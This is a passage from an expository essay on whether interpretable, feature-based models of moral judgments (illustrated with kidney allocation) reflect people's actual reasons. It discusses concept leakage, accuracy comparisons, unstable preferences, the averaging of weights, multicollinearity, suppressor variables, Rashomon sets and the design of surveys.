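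### Networks that have to use named concepts

Some developers build named categories into the network itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits prediction into two stages. In one example, a network uses a knee X-ray to estimate features that doctors use, such as bone spurs. A second model then predicts how severe the patient's arthritis is from those features alone. A doctor who sees that the network has got a feature wrong can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

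A hospital could do the same with kidneys. A deep network would take a patient's whole file and output four numbers: years waited, drinks per day, dependents and life years gained. The patient's score would be a weighted sum of these numbers. The hospital could still send B her letter, even though the inputs would come from a deep network.

However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the numbers a network enters in the boxes can also carry information that the labels don't describe, which the second stage then uses. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose that developers train both stages together to predict a surgeon's choices, and that the surgeon tends to pass over patients whose notes describe them as uncooperative. There is no box for being uncooperative, but the network can improve its predictions by entering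 2.4 drinks a day instead of 2 for these patients. This adds 0.12 to their penalty, and the letter would list the whole penalty under drinking.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the first stage only to fill in the boxes correctly and by making it enter whole numbers, though they may lose some accuracy. B could also catch this error herself, because she knows how much she drinks. She could not catch an error of a year in her life years gained, because nobody would have a true figure to compare with the network's estimate.

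## How well feature-based models predict moral judgments, and whether their features are people's reasons

The fourth premise of the argument for transparency is that the features in a moral model correspond to people's reasons. This premise depends on accuracy, because a model that often got a surgeon's choices wrong could hardly show why she made them. But accuracy is not enough, because a model might predict her choices very well while weighing patients in a way she never considered.

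### Accuracy with a handful of features

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when data consist of meaningful features, weighted sums and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks do. She rejects as a myth programmers' common assumption that a model people can read will be less accurate than a complicated one. She criticizes "black box" models, which are either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by their owners.

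When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained more from reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again than from the choice of algorithm. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial system with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage with images. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but says she has not come across one.

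A list of features that people have named as relevant is the kind of data she has in mind. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* compared about a dozen kinds of model on such data. The choices came from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, who ran two studies. The first used dependents, life gained, drinking and crime. The second used elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waited, obesity and the hours a patient could work after the transplant. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested it on the other 30%. These are the average shares of test choices that some of the models predicted correctly:

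| Model | Study One: 15 people, 4 features | Study Two: 40 people, 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Single decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| The researchers' own two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The weighted sum has the same form as the model that scored patients A and B, and it predicted at least as well as the network. The standard deviations are around 0.05, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The decision tree is also readable but did clearly worse, so a readable model still has to suit the data.

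The network had little room to improve on the weighted sum. Study One described patients by four features with three values each, which makes only 81 possible patients. The weighted sum treats the step from low to middle as equal to the step from middle to high, so a network could do better only by capturing unequal steps or interactions between features. The network also had little training data. Each participant in Study One gave about 383 usable answers, of which about 268 went into training. With eight inputs, four for each patient, and two layers of ten nodes, the network had 211 adjustable numbers, compared with four for the weighted sum.

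These results support Rudin's claim for choices between patients whom researchers have already reduced to four or five facts. They do not show how much accuracy would be lost by reducing real patients in that way. Participants saw only the features, so the models had all the information about each patient that the participants had. A surgeon also has the chart, her memory of the patient and perhaps a phone call from the family. A deep network that read the whole file might predict her decisions better than any sum of four features, but the experiment did not test one.

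### Accuracy when the outcome is medical

Medical and logistical outcomes depend on many more measurements, and readable models can be less accurate at predicting them. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried to predict which donated kidneys would be hard to place. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while people decline it. Coordinators can save time by going out of order, but this passes over patients with higher priority. The researchers predicted whether anyone would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers.

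They combined two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules extracted from a random forest. Each model recommended an action only if its 99% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a cut-off. When neither recommended an action, or the two recommended opposite actions, they used XGBoost, a black-box model. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it is not a deep network, but nobody can follow the whole model.

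On 21,574 test kidneys, the combined system of readable rules and XGBoost was right 80.2% of the time, and XGBoost alone was right 81.5% of the time. The researchers also assigned a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for needlessly taking an easy one out of order. The combined system's average penalty was 9.1% higher. This slightly understates how much worse the rules did, because the combined system left 6.5% of cases to XGBoost.

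The readable models lost little accuracy on the 79% of kidneys for which both recommended the same action. They were right 84.9% of the time, against 85.3% for XGBoost, the black box. The loss was larger where only the decision tree made a recommendation, with the tree right 56.5% of the time and XGBoost 65.8%. The test set included 2,738 kidneys that had been discarded despite being good by the usual quality index. The readable system would have flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost 2,079.

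Pollack and colleagues say it is well known that interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin claims only that it often doesn't, so the Pollack result limits her claim without refuting it. Because the Pollack system consisted of 113 rules, the researchers could have a language model compare each one with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six concerned kidneys with acute injuries, which recent studies suggest can do well after transplant. No panel of doctors has confirmed those proposals. But the comparison shows why accuracy on past decisions is a poor final test, since a model can score lower for disagreeing with a mistaken decision.

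This study predicted whether people would accept organs, which is not a moral judgment. It is still relevant to moral models because they take medical forecasts, such as life years gained, as inputs. A hospital might therefore lose no accuracy by using a readable moral score, but lose some by requiring the forecasts in that score to be readable too.

### How people say they decide

The twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed came from the American general public. Each was asked to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which features should count, chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Many of the explanations do not fit a weighted sum:

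| What some participants did | What a weighted sum does |
|---|---|
| Treated one dependent and two dependents alike | Counts the second as much as the first |
| Counted children only if the children or the patient were young | Counts them for every patient |
| Ignored a two-year difference in waiting as too small | Counts every year |
| Gave waiting more weight when the patients were otherwise similar | Gives it the same weight in every pair |
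| Gave a patient one point for each feature in that patient's favour | Counts how large each difference is |

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise changed a feature's values before comparing patients. One said the suffering was enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so this threshold had a medical rationale.

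Other participants relied on a single feature when a choice was hard. In one pair, patient A had a dependent but would gain only ten years of life, while B had no dependents and would gain twenty. One participant found this really difficult and chose B because of the extra years. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer.

Four of the twenty changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then found it hard to ignore because it seemed to indicate quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information might change their answer.

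The interviews also offer some support for weighted sums. The researchers showed participants five descriptions of how someone might decide, such as going with a gut feeling or following if-then rules. Many picked the one in which a person gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. But when asked for their weights, they could say only which features mattered more than others. Some also seemed to be describing the policy they would recommend rather than how they had just decided.

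In the interviews, people who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why, a further difficulty that would remain even if the weights were perfect. Some counted years on the waiting list as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest. Some counted drinking because it might damage the new kidney, others because they held patients responsible for past behaviour.

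A named feature may suggest people's reason for a judgment, but it does not always identify that reason. B learns from her letter that her two drinks a day counted 0.6 in A's favour. She could object that she intends to stop drinking, which would help if the people behind the model were worried about the new kidney, but not if they were blaming her for past conduct. Either attitude could produce a weight of −0.3 per drink, so she cannot tell from the weight which it was.

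Keswani and colleagues conclude that "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making." This conclusion carries extra weight because Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author, helped propose feature-based models. The evidence is limited because only twenty people took part, making three choices each, and what people say about their reasoning may differ from what moved them. Even so, the interviews count against assuming that when a weighted sum of features fits people's choices, people use those weights to decide.

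### A model that edits before it compares

Defenders of feature-based models can accept these findings, give up the weighted sum, and look for a richer model that people can still read and that comes closer to how they think. The two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which Sinnott-Armstrong also co-authored, is an attempt at this.

In the first stage, the model edits each feature, which means that it replaces the feature's value with a number of points. In the second, it compares the patients' points. If h is the editing rule for a feature, the score becomes:

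s = Σ [h(A's value) − h(B's value)], summed over all features

The probability of choosing A follows from s as before. The weighted sum is the special case in which h multiplies the value by a fixed weight. The two-stage model learns h from the person's choices and requires only that the points never change direction, so that if one dependent helps a patient, a second cannot hurt. In an invented example, the two models might treat dependents like this:

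| Number of dependents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a weighted sum | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Points after editing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose a scarce resource goes to a mother of two instead of a mother of one. In the weighted sum, the second child counted 0.4 against the mother of one, but in the edited version the number of children made no difference.

The editing rules can also depend on one other feature, which the researchers call the context. The computer picks the feature that best predicts choices held back for this purpose. This allows for people who count life years differently depending on whether a patient has children.

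The researchers derive this form from a few conditions that a sensible chooser might satisfy. For example, it should not matter which patient comes first on the page, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. If the effect of changing two features also follows from the effects of changing each one alone, the score must be a sum of separately edited features. The context relaxes this last condition.

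One participant in Study One, whom the researchers call P4, shows what the change of model can reveal. They fitted three models to P4's choices:

| Model | Accuracy | What it shows about P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.76 | Dependents and drinking matter most; crimes hardly matter |
| Decision tree | 0.70 | Dependents and drinking matter most; having any dependents matters much more than how many; life gained matters only for patients without dependents |
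| Two-stage model | 0.78 | All of the above, plus thresholds for drinking and life gained that depend on the number of dependents |

Suppose P4 had to choose between two parents, one of whom would live a decade longer with the kidney. The weighted sum has a single weight for life gained, so the extra decade counts the same for parents as for childless patients. The two-stage model does not count the extra decade, because both patients have children. The explanation given to a parent who was denied the kidney could therefore depend on which model the hospital had fitted.

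Accuracy gives little basis for choosing between the models. If P4 gave about as many answers as the average participant, each test used around 115 of them, so a difference of 0.02 is about two answers. The results also varied by 0.04 or 0.05 across the twenty random splits of the data. The models disagree because each imposes a different shape on the data. Correlated features are a separate problem and don't explain the disagreement, because the researchers drew the patients' features at random.

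To check whether the two-stage model recovers a real process, the researchers simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated chooser gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The weighted sum predicted 74% of this chooser's decisions and the two-stage model 76%. But only the two-stage model showed the jump at six years and the jump from no dependents to one. The weighted sum spread both jumps evenly over the whole range, so it misdescribed the rule even though its accuracy was only two percentage points lower.

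This supports the defenders' reply, but the model still cannot express everything found in the interviews. It edits each patient's features separately, whereas the participant who ignored a two-year difference in waiting was comparing the two patients. The model also cannot represent tallying. Someone who tallies gives one point to whichever patient has more dependents, whether the comparison is two against one, one against none or two against none. In a sum of edited values, the gap between two dependents and none must equal the other two gaps added together, so it would have to be two points. The two-stage model beat the weighted sum and the network for four of the five simulated choosers, but not for the one who simply tallied.

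It is also somewhat harder to read. With three values per feature and dependents as the context, P4's model needs around 30 numbers, while the weighted sum needs four. A letter about one decision could still be short, since it would quote only the points that applied to the two patients. The researchers say that user studies have yet to establish whether people understand and trust these models. They also acknowledge that their conditions describe how an ideal chooser would decide, so the model may capture what P4 would endorse on reflection rather than what P4 did.

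### Judgments that change from day to day

All of these models assume that a person's choices reflect one settled way of deciding. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people have one. Six of the 60 pairs of patients in each day's session were the same every time, though the researchers changed the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on. Three were easy and three were meant to be hard.

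On the easy pairs, nearly everyone gave the same answer every time. On the three hard pairs in Study Two, people departed from their own usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient had one elderly dependent, five years of waiting and ten years to gain, while the second was obese and had no dependents, three years of waiting and twenty years to gain. People chose the first patient in 53% of responses and the second in 47%. Only 5 of 52 participants answered consistently on all six pairs throughout the study.

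The simplest reading is that people changed their answers when they found the choice close. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. For the pair just described, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on the others. They were also less consistent when a weighted sum fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

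People's inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair of patients 86% of the time, a model that knows only the patients' features can be right about that pair at most 86% of the time. This limit may partly explain why such different models all score near 0.90.

Instability is a bigger problem for explanation, and its size depends on whether people apply one way of deciding inconsistently or switch to another. To find out which they do, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With logistic regression, models of the same person from two sessions agreed on about 85% of pairs in Study One and 83% in Study Two, while models of different people agreed on 80% and 78%.

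People appear to differ from themselves almost as much as they differ from others, partly because fitting a model to about fifty answers produces errors of its own. The researchers measured these errors by simulating a chooser who always followed a strict order of priorities, then fitting models to that chooser's answers in the same way. Those models agreed with one another on only about 90% of pairs in Study One and 89% in Study Two. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent. The rest, some five to seven percentage points, is the better estimate of real change between sessions.

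Even that much change matters for a close decision like the one between A and B. With a probability of 0.60 for A, the surgeon would still choose B fairly often. The model's weights summarise her general tendency across hundreds of choices, so they may leave out whatever led her to choose A on a particular occasion.

### What B might be asking

When B asks why she did not get the kidney, she could mean any of three things:

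- Why did the surgeon judge that A should have it?
- Was A the right choice?
- What led the hospital to give it to A?

When a hospital allocates kidneys by score, B's letter answers the question about the hospital, at least as far as the score goes. That would be true even if the model predicted nobody's judgments well. If an administrator had made up the weights, the letter would still correctly report how those weights produced the result. This kind of explanation therefore doesn't need the fourth premise.

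The question about the surgeon depends on whether a model's features are her reasons, and the evidence for that is weaker. Rudin warns that a model can imitate a black box almost perfectly while using completely different features, in which case it does not explain what the black box did. Likewise, a model that matches nine out of ten of the surgeon's choices might describe her reasoning or only imitate its results, and P4's three models show that choices alone may not reveal which. Asking the surgeon would help, as the interviews did, although she may not know all of her reasons.

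Even a faithful model of the surgeon's judgment doesn't establish that A was the right choice, because the judgment itself may be bad. Suppose the surgeon does penalise drinkers out of moral disapproval, and the model correctly shows this. B would then know why the surgeon decided against her, but she could still deny that the reason was a good one. Survey answers may also fall short of what an ideal observer would judge. In Study Two, participants typically took about six seconds over the repeated pairs, which is very little time to reflect on who should get a kidney.

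### One set of weights for many people

A public hospital would probably combine the judgments of many people rather than follow one surgeon's model. This can produce a rule that none of them holds.

Suppose everyone in a survey agrees that a decade of life gained counts 1.0 and a year of waiting 0.2. Half of them also count each dependent at 0.8 and ignore drinking. The other half ignore dependents and subtract 0.6 for each daily drink. Averaging their weights gives 0.4 per dependent and −0.3 per drink, which are exactly the weights in B's letter:

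| Whose weights | Life gained | Waiting | Drinks | Dependents | Total | Kidney goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who count dependents | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | B |
| Those who count drinking | +1.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.4 | A |
| The average | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 | A |

According to the letter, B's drinking counted against her and her dependent counted for her, but no respondent thinks that both matter. Half the respondents would have given her the kidney, and the other half would have turned her down by a much wider margin than the letter suggests. The average can also go against the majority. If 60% of respondents counted only dependents and 40% counted only drinking, the total would be +0.2, and A would get the kidney although most respondents favoured B.

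Averaging across respondents can also hide thresholds. Suppose there are five equal groups of respondents, and each gives a patient one point for having waited at least a set number of years. The thresholds for the five groups are three, four, five, six and seven years. On average, each year from the third to the seventh then adds 0.2 points. A weighted sum would fit the averages exactly over that range, even though each respondent gives a point only for reaching a single threshold.

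A model's accuracy in predicting moral judgments is not evidence that people reason as it does. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared a separate model for each participant with one model for the whole group, using data from the same Duke survey project. It tested XGBoost, random forests and neural networks. On one dataset, the individual models averaged 91% to 92% accuracy and the group models 90% to 92%. On the other, the group version of XGBoost did slightly better than the individual ones, at 90.9% against 89.9%. A group model can therefore predict individual choices about as well as models of each person, although the group models also received details such as participants' location and response times, which may have helped to tell people apart.

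Keswani and colleagues suggest combining interviews like theirs with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a question and tries to agree on a policy. An assembly might settle on the same weights that averaging would have produced, but its members could explain why they chose those weights, so a hospital could give B their reasons along with the weights.

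## When the features are correlated with each other

The letter to B gives each of four features its own number. The model's builder has to estimate those numbers from choices, which is hard when two features are correlated. Among real patients, the young usually have more years to gain from a transplant. A surgeon who nearly always chooses the younger patient therefore nearly always chooses the one with more to gain, and her choices reveal little about which of the two influenced her. Statisticians call this multicollinearity, which means that a model's features are correlated strongly enough to make their separate weights uncertain.

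### The cost in certainty

The standard error of a weight is the typical size of the error in its estimate, and the square of the standard error is the estimate's variance. When two features have a correlation of r, the variance of each weight grows by the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Variance inflation factor | Growth in standard error |
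|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 times |

At a correlation of 0.95, a researcher needs about ten times as many choices to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and a reasonable guide for models of choices. With more than two features, analysts replace r² with the share of one feature's variation that all the others together can predict, so several moderate correlations can reduce precision as much as one strong correlation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Multicomponent Concrete*, a study of building materials, uses this measure.

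Analysts disagree about how much correlation is too much. *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* lists 3, 5 and 10 as common cut-offs for the variance inflation factor, which for two features correspond to correlations of about 0.82, 0.89 and 0.95. It recommends judging the practical effect by removing one of the correlated features and checking whether the standard errors and the interpretation change. According to *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis*, a study of British voting, analysts can ignore the problem among background variables whose weights nobody interprets. A hospital that only wanted to predict a surgeon's choices between ordinary patients could ignore it too, but a letter like B's can't, because it interprets every weight.

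### Three models that nearly agree

In an invented hospital, the average patient is 55 years old and would gain 12 years from a transplant. The standard deviation is 10 years for age and 4 years for life years gained. Youth and life years gained have a correlation of 0.95. The modeller standardises both features by expressing each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A patient of 65 scores −1 for youth, and a patient who would gain 8 years scores −1 for life years gained.

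Suppose three models fit the hospital's past decisions about equally well. One counts only life years gained, one counts only youth, and a mixed model weights the two equally. If both features follow a bell curve, the life-years model and the youth model rank 90% of random pairs of patients in the same order, and the mixed model agrees with each of them on 95%. Most of the disagreements are near-ties, where the surgeon's own choices would be erratic.

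The data allow a precise estimate of the two features' combined weight, but not of how that weight is divided between them. Suppose each weight would have a standard error of 0.10 if the features were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard error rises to 0.32. An estimated weight of 0.5 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 1.13, which includes the feature's weight in all three models. The sum of the two weights still has a standard error of only about 0.10.

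The models give different answers about unusual patients. A healthy 70-year-old who would gain 10 years is competing with a typical 65-year-old who would gain 8:

| Model | Score of the 70-year-old | Score of the 65-year-old | Kidney goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years only | −0.5 | −1.0 | The 70-year-old |
| Mixed | −1.0 | −1.0 | Tie |
| Youth only | −1.5 | −1.0 | The 65-year-old |

Fewer than two patients in a thousand at this hospital would be so much healthier than their age suggests, so past decisions contain almost no evidence about them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes the general point that models can give similar predictions for one range of cases and behave quite differently outside it.

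Even when all the models produce the same outcome, the reasons for it differ. A typical 65-year-old would lose to a typical 45-year-old under every model. Depending on which model the hospital had fitted, he would learn that he lost because the other patient had more years to gain, because the other patient was younger, or for both reasons.

### Large weights for features that nobody cared about

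More data would eventually fix the weights in that example, but another problem remains even when every weight is right. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors that record brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One picks up the signal that the researchers want, mixed with the patient's heartbeat. The other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the pure signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who read those weights as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that both sensors had detected the signal.

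Statisticians call a feature like the heartbeat recording a suppressor. It is unrelated to the outcome, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that is related to it. In another of their examples, one measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and the other 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

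Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure differs with age, a model would still need a patient's age to judge whether a reading was high.

The same thing could happen with kidneys. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and a surgeon counts 0.1 against a patient for every point above normal. A model that receives blood pressure and age separately will fit her decisions perfectly with a weight of −0.1 per point of pressure and +0.05 per year of age. Two patients, aged 30 and 60, both have a reading of 130, which is normal at 60 but 15 points too high at 30, so the older patient wins by 1.5. In its letter, the hospital would tell the younger patient that their blood pressures were the same and that the other patient's extra thirty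 years had counted 1.5 in that patient's favour.

Every number in that letter is correct, and people recognise both features. But the young patient would conclude that the surgeon prefers older people, when she has no preference about age. Older patients do not score better on average if their readings are no further above normal for their age than younger patients' readings are. The letter would give the surgeon's actual reason if the modeller replaced the two features with one, "blood pressure above normal for the patient's age".

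*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in concluding that such cases refute the widely held view, for which it cites Rudin, that linear models are easy to interpret. The young patient can follow this model from input to output, which Selbst and Barocas took as the minimum for understanding. But the argument for transparency also requires that she be able to read the surgeon's reasons off the weights, and she cannot. Haufe and colleagues make a more careful claim in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They accept that a simple model can make some interpretations easier, but argue that the usual reading of its weights assumes that the features are independent.

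The neuroimaging article proposes a correction, which is to replace each feature's weight with a measure of how strongly the feature varies with the model's score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that in a simple example this correction gives a suppressor no importance. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values, can still credit the suppressor. In the blood pressure case, the correction would give age a value of zero, but it would not help the 70-year-old. For the model that counts only life years, it gives life years a value of 1 and youth a value of 0.95, because youth rises with the score. For the model that counts only youth, it gives life years 0.95 and youth 1. The corrected numbers are stable because they hardly distinguish between the two models, which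 would give the kidney to different people.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In the paper's example, one model attributes a loan refusal mainly to the applicant's income, and another, equally accurate, attributes it mainly to credit history.

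This lets whoever picks the model choose one for the explanation it gives, a practice called x-hacking. A hospital that feared complaints about age discrimination could fit all three models, adopt the one that counts only life years, and truthfully tell every older patient that age had a weight of zero. The patients would not know that a model based entirely on age had fitted the decisions equally well.

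Woźnica and colleagues measured how much a set of good models disagrees about which features are important. For each feature, they found the share of good models that rank it among the few most important, then subtracted the largest share from 1. A result of 0 means that at least one feature is important in all the good models. A result of 0.6 means that no feature is important in more than 40% of them. They compared two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon's sets of good models were larger than H2O's and had more stable explanations, although the researchers had limited H2O to 20 models. One therefore cannot tell from the number of good models how much their explanations differ.

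Weighted sums can also differ in which features they rank as important while being almost equally accurate. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions, the same kind of model that scored A and B, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the split of patients into training and test groups and the penalty on large weights. The models with the strongest and weakest penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 splits under strong penalties and 87 under weak ones.

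A genetic dataset has far more features than any list of reasons for allocating kidneys, so the study cannot show how large the effect would be with five features. It does show that a readable form and high accuracy do not guarantee a unique explanation. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives a simpler case with simulated data, where the researchers knew the true features. The good models recovered nearly all of them, but often included feature 599 instead of the true feature, 600, because the two were almost interchangeable.

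### Curves and shared credit

Additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, as participant P4's two-stage model does, have a version of the same problem. Statisticians call it concurvity when curves for some features can imitate the contribution of another, which can happen even when the ordinary correlation is zero. Suppose that patients in their forties usually have children at home, while younger and older patients usually do not. The correlation between age and dependents might be zero, and the variance inflation factor would then be 1 and would not reveal the problem. But a curve for age that peaked in the forties could reproduce much of the contribution of a feature for dependents. A patient might then learn that middle age had counted in the other patient's favour when the surgeon had been thinking of children.

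The two-stage model could not make that mistake, because its points for a feature cannot switch between rising and falling as the feature increases. It could still put a jump in points at 20 life years gained when the jump belongs at age 50, or the reverse. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues report that additive models can mislead readers about suppressors too.

SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over every possible order, does not escape either. It comes in two versions, and they give different answers when features are correlated. One changes each feature by itself and leaves the others alone. For a weighted sum, it returns the numbers in B's letter. The other fills in any feature that has not yet entered with the value that the known features would lead one to expect. For the healthy 70-year-old, compared with an average patient under the model that counts only life years, they give:

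| Version of SHAP | Credit to life years | Credit to age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one feature alone | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Fills in from the correlation | +0.21 | −0.71 | −0.50 |

The second row averages the results from two orders. If his age enters first, the method attributes −1.43, the expected life-years score for a 70-year-old, to his age. It then attributes +0.93 to his life years because his actual gain is better than expected. If his life years enter first, they account for the whole −0.50 and his age adds nothing. Averaging the two produces a letter in which his age lowered his score by 0.71, even though the model does not use age.

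Changing one feature alone is faithful to the formula, so it is the better choice for a hospital that allocates by score. But it reflects only the weights the modeller happened to get, so it cannot show that another model would have fitted just as well. Filling in from the correlation has the opposite fault, because it hides the differences between models. For the typical 65-year-old, it splits the credit almost equally between age and life years whichever of the three models the hospital uses.

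### Surveys can break the correlation

These difficulties all arise because real patients' features are correlated. Researchers writing a survey can instead invent the patients. If they draw each feature at random, a healthy 70-year-old appears as often as a frail one, and the variance inflation factor stays close to 1.

Freedman and colleagues' survey shows the advantage of uncorrelated features. Its eight profiles cover every combination of two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health, so the three features are exactly uncorrelated. Averaged over the other features, younger profiles were chosen 69% of the time and older ones 31%. Light drinkers were chosen 66% of the time and heavy drinkers 34%, and healthy patients 59% of the time and those with cancer in remission 41%. None of these figures is affected by younger patients being healthier or drinking less, because the younger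 profiles in the survey were no healthier than the older ones and drank just as much.

Researchers can leave out absurd combinations with little loss of precision. Suppose a survey uses three ages and three levels of life years gained, and omits the oldest patients with the largest gain and the youngest with the smallest. Across the seven remaining combinations, the correlation between youth and life years is 0.5, and the standard errors grow by only about 15%.

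Researchers who fit a model to a hospital's past decisions can't choose the cases, because the records contain only the patients and organs that turned up. Pollack and colleagues warn that such records show what people did, not what they should have done. One of the simpler models in their comparison predicted whether a donated kidney would be hard to place from five facts: the donor's age, whether the donor was a child, diabetes, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) and the official quality index. The index is calculated partly from age, diabetes and creatinine. This overlap need not harm the predictions, but a doctor who wanted to know how much the donor's age mattered would find its effect split across three of the five weights, those for age, child status and the index.

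The objection from multicollinearity is much stronger against some feature-based moral models than others. It largely doesn't apply to models trained on survey answers about invented conflicts, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. If a hospital skipped the survey and fitted the same formula to its own files, its letter would look the same but deserve much less trust.

### What respondents read into a profile

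Even a cleanly estimated weight reflects whatever respondents had in mind when they read the feature. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), point out that people who learn one fact in a survey infer others. Someone who reads that a foreign country is a democracy may also imagine that it is rich or friendly, so the effect of the word "democracy" includes the effect of those guesses. Randomising the stated facts does not remove the effect of the guesses, because respondents base their guesses on those facts.

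Freedman and colleagues told participants each patient's age but not how long the patient would live, so the 38-point gap between young and old includes the effect of everything participants inferred from a patient being 30 or 70. In Chan and colleagues' survey on ventilators, most of the reasons given for counting age were medical, which suggests that these inferences matter a great deal. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* used surveys that stated the years each patient would gain but not the patient's age. Participants could still guess that someone with thirty years to gain was fairly young. Neither design can show whether age matters in itself.

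The experiment that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose could show whether age is only a proxy for life expectancy. A simple version would use pairs like these:

| Pair | If age is only a proxy | If age also counts in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 and 60, both with 15 years to gain | About even | Most choose the 40-year-old |
| Aged 40 with 10 years to gain, aged 60 with 20 | Most choose the 60-year-old | Depends on the two weights |

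The result would change the explanation patients receive. If age were only a proxy, the researchers could remove it from the model, and an older patient who was not chosen would learn that he had fewer years to gain. He could then ask for a better forecast. If age counted in itself, perhaps because people think that everyone should have a chance to reach old age, a better forecast would not help him, and his letter would have to include his age as a reason.

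The experiment would not remove every confound. Participants might doubt that a particular 60-year-old had twenty years to gain and assume a smaller figure. The model would then give youth a positive weight that reflected their disbelief rather than any view about age. Participants might also infer a better quality of life from youth, so another experiment would need to state quality of life. Randomisation would not resolve the blood pressure case either, because a surgeon who judged blood pressure by what is normal for a patient's age would still produce a positive weight for age in a survey with independent features.

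### Which patients the survey shows

The mix of invented patients also affects the weights. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), show that the average effect of a feature in such surveys depends on which values of the other features respondents see. Researchers usually show all values equally often, though the values seldom occur equally often in life.

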